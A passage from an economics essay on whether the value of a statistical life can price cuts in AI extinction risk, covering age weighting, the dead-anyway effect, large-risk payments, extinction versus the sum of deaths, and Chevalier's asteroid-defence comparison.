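The table shows the value of cutting the chance of several such diseases by 1 in 10,000. It uses the world VSL of $2.7 million, $67,500 per year of life, and the remaining years given earlier for the three age groups.

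| Who the disease would kill | Average years lost | Value counting lives | Value counting years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion people of all ages | 45 | $1.35 trillion | $1.52 trillion |
| 5 billion, including everyone 65 and over but nobody under 15 | 36 | $1.35 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| 5 billion, including everyone under 15 but nobody 65 and over | 52 | $1.35 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| 500 million, all 65 and over | 12 | $135 billion | $41 billion |
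| 500 million, all under 15 | 68 | $135 billion | $230 billion |

When a disease kills 5 billion people, most of them must be of working age, whichever groups it spares, so the possible totals of life-years lost differ by less than half. When it kills 500 million, the deaths can all fall in one age group, and the highest total is more than five times the lowest. Many of the measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend would also prevent these smaller disasters, so an analyst who counts that benefit still has to decide how to treat age.

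The choice also affects whom to protect first. COVID-19 became so much deadlier with age that vaccinating the oldest people saved both the most lives and the most years of life, a result examined in *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* (2026). If a disease killed all ages at the same rate, a dose would save as many lives in a nursing home as in a school, but far more years of life in the school. Nobody knows which ages an engineered disease would kill, and the 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults, so COVID-19 is a poor default. A more sensible default would be deaths spread evenly across ages, reported alongside totals for diseases that kill mainly the old and mainly the young.

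## Can a figure built from small risks be applied to the death of everyone?

Multiplying the world's 8.3 billion people by $14.2 million each gives about $118 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of world output. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) apply the VSLs that American agencies use to the whole US population and get about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of everything the country will produce over the next 40 years. Nobody could ever pay such sums, which seems to prove that the method breaks down at this scale.

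The $118 quadrillion figure comes from taking the rate at which people pay to remove tiny risks and applying it to certain death for everyone. It isn't the value of any policy, because no safety measure turns certain extinction into certain survival. A measure that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1,420 to someone with a VSL of $14.2 million, as much as an equal cut in their risk of dying in a car crash.

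Whether the VSL applies therefore depends more on the size of the cut in each person's risk than on the size of the disaster. An operation that lowers one patient's risk of death by 1 in 10 is a harder case for the VSL than a 1-in-10,000 cut in the risk of extinction, even though the operation can save only one life. This defence of the VSL works only if the cuts are small and people pay only for their own survival. Some proposed cuts in AI risk are large, and most people would also pay to keep their families alive.

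### The formula, and the chance of dying anyway

Suppose a person has wealth w and will die this year with probability p. Let u(w) be their wellbeing if they live, and v(w) the value they place on dying and leaving w behind. The standard formula is

VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) ÷ ((1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w))

The numerator is the difference in utility between living and dying. The denominator is the expected utility of one more dollar, which is worth u′(w) to someone who lives and v′(w) to someone who dies and can only leave it to others. Dividing by the denominator converts the difference in utility into dollars.

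Most people would rather have a dollar to spend than a dollar to leave to their heirs, so u′(w) is larger than v′(w). A higher chance of death therefore lowers the expected value of a dollar, which is the denominator of the VSL, and so raises the VSL. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect, and note that someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure. They also apply it to Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. People tend to value removing one of four bullets less than removing a single bullet, but a rational player should pay more to remove one of the four, since there is an even chance that the money will be no use to them afterwards.

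A person's background risk of dying has little effect on the VSL at ordinary levels, but if money left behind at death is worth nothing to them, a 10 per cent risk raises the VSL by 11 per cent and a 50 per cent risk doubles it. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculates that a person with $60,000 and a 1 per cent risk of dying would pay $992 to cut that risk by 1 in 10,000, and $1,950 for the same cut if the risk were 50 per cent.

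Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent needs a VSL twice the official one only for money they would otherwise have kept until after the catastrophe. In Jones's spending model, people pay for safety out of what they would have consumed before the danger arrives, when they are alive in either case, so no doubling is needed. The adjustment does apply to savings. A person who sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster in ten years has less reason to protect a pension for 2050, and might give it up more readily for safety research or for other spending before the disaster.

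Pratt and Zeckhauser think that governments should remove the dead-anyway effect when they spend public money. A dying patient's dollars have lost much of their value to the patient, but the taxpayers who fund the treatment are mostly healthy. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore multiply the patient's willingness to pay by the value of a dollar to the patient and divide by the value of a dollar to the average citizen. With extinction, the people at risk are also the people who pay, so the two values are equal and the formula leaves willingness to pay unchanged.

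Insurance can't remove the effect here either. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) observes that the usual explanation depends on people having no access to annuities and life insurance. An annuity pays people more while they live in return for money they would have left at death. The extra money comes from annuity holders who die, so if everyone dies at once, no one is left to receive it.

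### What people would pay to remove a large risk

Pratt and Zeckhauser also describe a "high-payment" effect, which lowers how much people will pay. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a risk that is spread among all its members and adds up to a tenth of an expected death. One person bearing that one-in-ten risk alone would be unlikely to pay $1 million, because each dollar given up hurts more than the last.

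Jones uses a utility function that makes it possible to work out this exactly. Measure consumption so that a normal year equals 1. Wellbeing from consuming c in a year is then a constant minus 1 ÷ c. If a person gives up a share s of one year's consumption, their wellbeing falls by 1 ÷ (1 − s) − 1, which simplifies to s ÷ (1 − s). In return, their chance of keeping the rest of their life rises, and Jones values that life at 180 years of consumption. The most they would pay is the share at which the loss equals the gain:

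s ÷ (1 − s) = risk removed × 180

This looks like his rule for the best share of income to spend on safety, but it gives the most a person would pay to remove a given risk. The table compares it with simple multiplication, using annual consumption of $56,000.

| Risk removed | Simple multiplication, share of a year's consumption | Exact payment, share of a year's consumption | Exact payment per expected death prevented |
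|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 1.8 per cent | $9.9 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 18 per cent | 15 per cent | $8.5 million |
| 1 per cent | 180 per cent | 64 per cent | $3.6 million |
| 10 per cent | 1,800 per cent | 95 per cent | $0.5 million |

The VSL remains a decent guide for risks up to about 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the VSL by the risk overstates the payment by a factor of almost 3 at a risk of 1 in 100, and by a factor of about 19 at 1 in 10.

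Part of the shortfall comes from demanding the whole payment in one year. If the person can spread it evenly over ten years, the condition for a risk of 1 per cent becomes 10 × s ÷ (1 − s) = 1.8. They would then give up about 15 per cent of consumption each year, or 1.5 years' worth in all, much closer to the 1.8 from multiplication. For a risk of 10 per cent, they would give up 64 per cent a year. In general, multiplying by the VSL works as well for a risk paid for over ten years as for one a tenth the size paid for in a single year. AI safety programmes normally run for years, so the VSL can be applied to somewhat larger risks than the table suggests.

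A person can spread a payment over time by borrowing or selling assets. A country can't do this so easily, because the researchers and computers have to come from what it produces now. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) point out in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* that a country could cut investment instead of consumption, which would also spread the cost and give an answer between the exact payment and simple multiplication.

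Hall and his co-authors applied the same reasoning to COVID-19, estimating how much of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid the deaths the disease would cause if nobody did anything. Their approximate formula multiplies the death rate, the years of life each victim loses, and the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With an early death rate estimate of 0.81 per cent, 14.5 years lost per victim and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the answer is 70.5 per cent. It fell to 41 per cent once they allowed for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last. With a lower death rate of 0.44 per cent, the approximate formula gave 38 per cent, or 28 per cent with that allowance. Valuing a year of life at five or seven years of consumption changed the 41 per cent only to 37 or 45 per cent.

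Forty-one per cent of consumption was about $6.1 trillion. Greenstone and Nigam estimated $7.9 trillion in the same period, even though they assumed a million fewer deaths. Hall and colleagues say the curvature of their utility function accounts for more than the whole gap. Even at a death rate below 1 per cent, this correction mattered more than several of the assumptions people argued about in public.

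The corrected figures may still be too high. Hammitt did a similar calculation without choosing a utility function. He assumed instead that the VSL falls as people spend their wealth. If the elasticity of the VSL with respect to wealth is 1, a person with $60,000 would pay $9,210 to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000 and $48,600 to remove a risk of 1 in 100. If it is 3, at the top of the estimates, they would pay $8,040 and $31,100. Hammitt finds the $9,210 payment conceivable but the $48,600 payment implausible, because an American household with an income of about $60,000 spends roughly $18,600 a year on housing and $7,200 on food, and would have to cut into that spending to pay so much.

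The usual evidence on the VSL makes this problem worse. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (slides that are misdated, since they respond to Jones's 2025 paper), calculates that income elasticities of the VSL of 0.5 to 1, which many studies find, imply a curvature (relative risk aversion) of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, while Jones uses 2. At a curvature of 0.5, someone facing a 1 per cent risk would give up 99 per cent of a year's consumption to remove it, which hardly anyone could survive. A curve fitted to people's choices about tiny risks gives nonsense here, which is a reason not to extrapolate it to large risks.

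Better surveys might help. Respondents often ignore the size of a cut in risk, perhaps partly because the cuts are too small to mean much to them. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, therefore propose estimating the VSL from cuts big enough to express in whole percentages, which people find easier to understand.

The correction affects some existing AI estimates far more than others. Shulman and Thornley's cautious case lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points. With their VSL of $7 million, the exact payment is only about 6 per cent below the simple product, so their measures still pass a cost-benefit test. Jones's model already contains the correction. It matters much more for Gan's scenario, in which safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 11 points. If the catastrophe killed everyone,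 simple multiplication would value that cut at more than $530 trillion for the United States. The exact payment is about $18 trillion if it has to come from one year's consumption, or about $140 trillion if it can come from ten years' consumption. Either sum is still enough to justify losing two months' worth of AI service.

### Deaths as a fall in consumption

To compare disasters that kill people with disasters that make people poorer, such as deep recessions, Martin and Pindyck needed to express a death as a loss of consumption. They couldn't set the dead person's consumption to zero, because their utility function would make the loss infinite. Instead, they used the VSL to find the fall in a living person's consumption that would be as bad as a death.

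They set the VSL at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, near the middle of the estimates. With a relative risk aversion of 2, death is then as bad as an 88 per cent fall in consumption. Their formula gives 74 per cent at a risk aversion of 3 and 64 per cent at 4, although the paper's printed figures imply 73 and 58 per cent. At a risk aversion of 2, an event that kills 5 per cent of the population at random and leaves the survivors' incomes unchanged is as bad as a 26 per cent fall in everyone's consumption, and one that kills 10 per cent is as bad as a 41 per cent fall.

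They then calculated what share of consumption Americans would permanently give up to eliminate pandemics. In the low-risk case, modelled on the past century, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4 per cent of the population. Americans would give up around 10 per cent of consumption in this case, and 18 per cent if pandemics came twice as often. Cutting the VSL from seven to three times lifetime consumption roughly halves both figures, but they remain far above what the country spends.

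About 40 per cent of the first figure and 35 per cent of the second come from the threat of economic disasters. A pandemic is worse if it strikes people who may also be poor, so removing one danger is worth more while the other remains. In the low-risk case, people would give up 23 per cent of consumption to avoid economic disasters, but less than 31 per cent to avoid both dangers. Adding separately estimated payments for AI, pandemics and recessions would therefore overstate what people would pay for all three.

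Jones treats other deadly risks differently in his model. He includes them in the discount factor, because surviving AI is worth less to someone who may die in a nuclear war soon afterwards. Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 0.3 per cent a decade. At that rate, the adjustment lowers the value of survival by only about half a per cent over the thirty years that Jones's representative person has left.

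Converting deaths into lost consumption gives awkward results when taken further. Martin and Pindyck remark that, for most people, living on a quarter of normal consumption is far preferable to death. Yet at a risk aversion of 3, the value they use for their main results, death is as bad as living on 26 per cent of normal consumption, so living on a quarter counts as slightly worse than dying. A quarter of average American consumption is about $14,000 a year, more than most people in the world live on. Either the utility function falls too steeply at low incomes or the VSL understates how much people mind dying when death is likely. In both cases, people would pay more than the method estimates. Martin and Pindyck, however, think that adding up VSLs based on small risks overstates what society would pay when very many lives are at stake.

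The method also treats a dead person as still having a small fixed share of a survivor's consumption. At a risk aversion of 3, this makes an extra dollar count about 15 times as much for the dead person as for a survivor, though Martin and Pindyck assume elsewhere that money matters more to the living. This is a minor oddity in a pandemic that kills 4 per cent, but in an extinction it would put most of the weight on money that nobody could spend.

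### When everyone dies together

If people paid only for their own safety, their payments would not depend on how many others died with them, and adding up those payments would be correct for extinction. Economists often make this assumption for convenience. Pratt and Zeckhauser leave out what anyone else would pay to preserve a person's life, and Jones counts a death from AI like any other death. The assumption is reasonable for wage-risk studies, where a roofer's fall kills the roofer and leaves the family alive.

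Extinction changes v(w), the term in the formula for the value of dying and leaving money behind. A parent can take comfort in what the children will inherit. If the children die too, that comfort is lost and an extra dollar in the estate is worth nothing. Both changes raise the VSL. The loss of the extra dollar's value adds at most about 1 per cent when the background risk is 1 per cent. The loss of comfort could matter more. If the prospect of providing for one's family makes up for a tenth of what a person loses by dying, losing that prospect raises the VSL by about 11 per cent. Nobody has measured the real fraction, and it presumably varies a great deal between a single worker of 25 and a grandmother.

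Concern for the family also gives one reason to lower the figure. Part of what a parent pays for a safer car is to protect the family from grief and lost earnings. Extinction leaves no one to grieve or lose income, so that part of the payment no longer applies. For most parents, though, the danger to their children would outweigh this reduction many times over.

Suppose a mother of two has a VSL of $14.2 million and values each child's safety as much as her own. She would pay $1,420 to cut her own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and $4,260 for the same cut for all three of them. Multiplying the VSL by the population already counts the extra $2,840, at $1,420 per child. The total is too low only if other people, such as the father, grandparents or friends, would also pay to protect the children. But the parents share a budget, so they can't both spend the same money. Wage studies can't show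 how much other people's willingness to pay would add, because a dangerous job rarely puts a worker's children at risk.

Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. People who want humanity to continue, or want their language and work to outlast them, would lose something that no sum of VSLs includes. Jones's optional allowance for future generations could represent this loss, but his main results leave it out. Some philosophers doubt that the end of humanity would be bad apart from the deaths, and on their view the sum is complete. Hammitt also lists dread and catastrophic scale among the reasons for a higher VSL, but finds only weak evidence on how much higher it should be.

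Most of these considerations suggest the sum is too low. The main evidence that it is too high is what governments actually spend.

### What asteroid defence implies

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI, but she objects to the benchmarks he uses to decide how much. He has to assume that the cost of losing all human life equals the sum of the costs of losing each life, and she doubts that people's spending supports this. COVID-19 and ordinary safety rules also differ from extinction because those who take precautions get most of the protection. A person who stays at home lowers their own risk most of all, and a government that funds a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, whereas no country can keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself.

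She considers asteroids a better comparison, because a large one could kill everyone and no country could deflect it for its own benefit alone. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90 per cent of nearby asteroids 140 metres or more across by 2020, but provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

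Chevalier calculates the value of life implied by this spending as follows:

1. An asteroid that could end civilization strikes about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city strikes about once in 20,000 years, with a 2 per cent chance of hitting the United States. Together these give a yearly risk to the country of about 2.4 in a million.
2. NASA's work has perhaps halved that risk, which lowers it by 12 in a million over ten years.
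3. Among 340 million Americans, this prevents about 4,080 expected deaths.
4. The work cost $3 billion, on a generous estimate, so each expected death prevented cost about $0.75 million.

Jones's benchmark for a danger ten years away is $7.5 million. Chevalier concludes that spending on existential risk from AI is far below what the value of a statistical life would justify.

The arithmetic wrongly counts a city-destroying asteroid as if it would kill all 340 million Americans, when it would kill the people of one city and perhaps its surroundings. If we count only the asteroids that could end civilization, NASA prevented about 2,400 expected deaths at roughly $1.2 million each, which is still less than a sixth of the benchmark. However, counting only ten years of benefit makes the cost per death too high if, as she assumes, the cut in risk is permanent. If the cut lasts 30 years without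 much further spending, the cost per death is a third as high.

A more serious difficulty is that $0.75 million is the price paid, and people could be willing to pay far more. A family that buys a $20 smoke alarm hasn't shown that it would refuse to pay $200. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming constant returns, which means that another $3 billion would have bought the same amount of extra safety and the government chose not to buy it. She accepts that returns may be worse than constant, that DART may have worked better than anyone expected, and that monitoring costs will continue, all of which would raise the implied value. Still, Congress left its own search programme mostly unfunded for a decade, which is fair evidence that it passed up cheap protection.

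European spending falls short by about the same proportion as American spending. Chevalier's generous estimate is that Europe spends $193 million a year, about half the American amount per head, and European VSLs are also about half the American ones. Other countries spend almost nothing.

Climate change is a more encouraging comparison. Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of its national output on reducing and preventing climate damage. That is roughly a thousand times the $300 million it spent on asteroid defence in 2025, even though the benefits of lower emissions also spread across the world. Some of the money buys power stations and insulation that are useful anyway, so only part of it is spending on safety. But it shows that a shared danger can attract large sums when voters understand it and industries profit from dealing with it.

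### Why the spending might be so low

One explanation Chevalier considers is that people really do regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths. If so, the VSL is the wrong figure. But in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of American adults gave asteroid defence the highest priority for NASA, and only 9 per cent thought NASA should not work on it. A public that cared little about extinction would be unlikely to answer this way, although respondents did not have to say how much they would pay.

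She also suggests that people would pay a great deal but can't judge tiny probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians. The problem could be worse for AI, because experts disagree about the probability and voters can't tell whether the government is spending enough. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president were maintaining funding for asteroid defence while cutting spending on AI risk.

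Jones can answer the first part of her criticism. His model concerns what a well-informed person should be willing to pay, and he thinks governments underspend, so their low spending doesn't surprise him. Chevalier accepts that his figures may be right as a standard for what people ought to spend, provided extinction counts as the sum of individual lives. But if any low budget can be dismissed as a mistake, no evidence from public spending could count against the VSL. Defenders of the VSL therefore need a reason to trust workers' choices over Congress's. A fairly good one is that workers bear the risk themselves and get the extra pay, whereas a member of Congress who neglects asteroids will probably never face the consequences, though no worker in a wage study was making a choice about extinction.

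Gans, who attended the conference where Chevalier and Jones debated this, thinks that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its development drastically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable economically. On that view, spending on safety is low because safety is expensive, which implies little about what lives are worth. This explanation doesn't apply to asteroid defence, because deflecting asteroids doesn't require anyone to give up a profitable industry.

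Jones's model doesn't adequately address Chevalier's point about other countries, because it has a single representative person who pays for safety and gets all the benefit. If the United States funds research on making AI safe, other countries can use the results without paying. If it restricts its own developers, other countries may speed up, especially poorer ones that need the growth more, and the danger could rise. Jones described a similar problem among AI companies in his interview with Gilson. Each company reasons that slowing down alone would change little, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it doesn't slow down. Among other things, he suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research and making international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

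Spending on safety can be worthwhile for a country even if others pay nothing. Even at the benchmark of $7.5 million, avoiding Chevalier's 4,080 expected deaths is worth about $31 billion to Americans, ten times what NASA spent. A government may still delay in the hope that another will act first.

If other countries respond by taking more risks, they cancel some of the safety that the money bought. An analyst should allow for this by reducing the estimated cut in risk, not by changing the VSL, because the amount Americans would pay for a given cut stays the same. Shulman and Thornley's cautious case has benefits of $646 billion and costs of $400 billion, so their measures would fail a cost-benefit test if other countries' reactions cancelled more than about 38 per cent of the reduction in risk.
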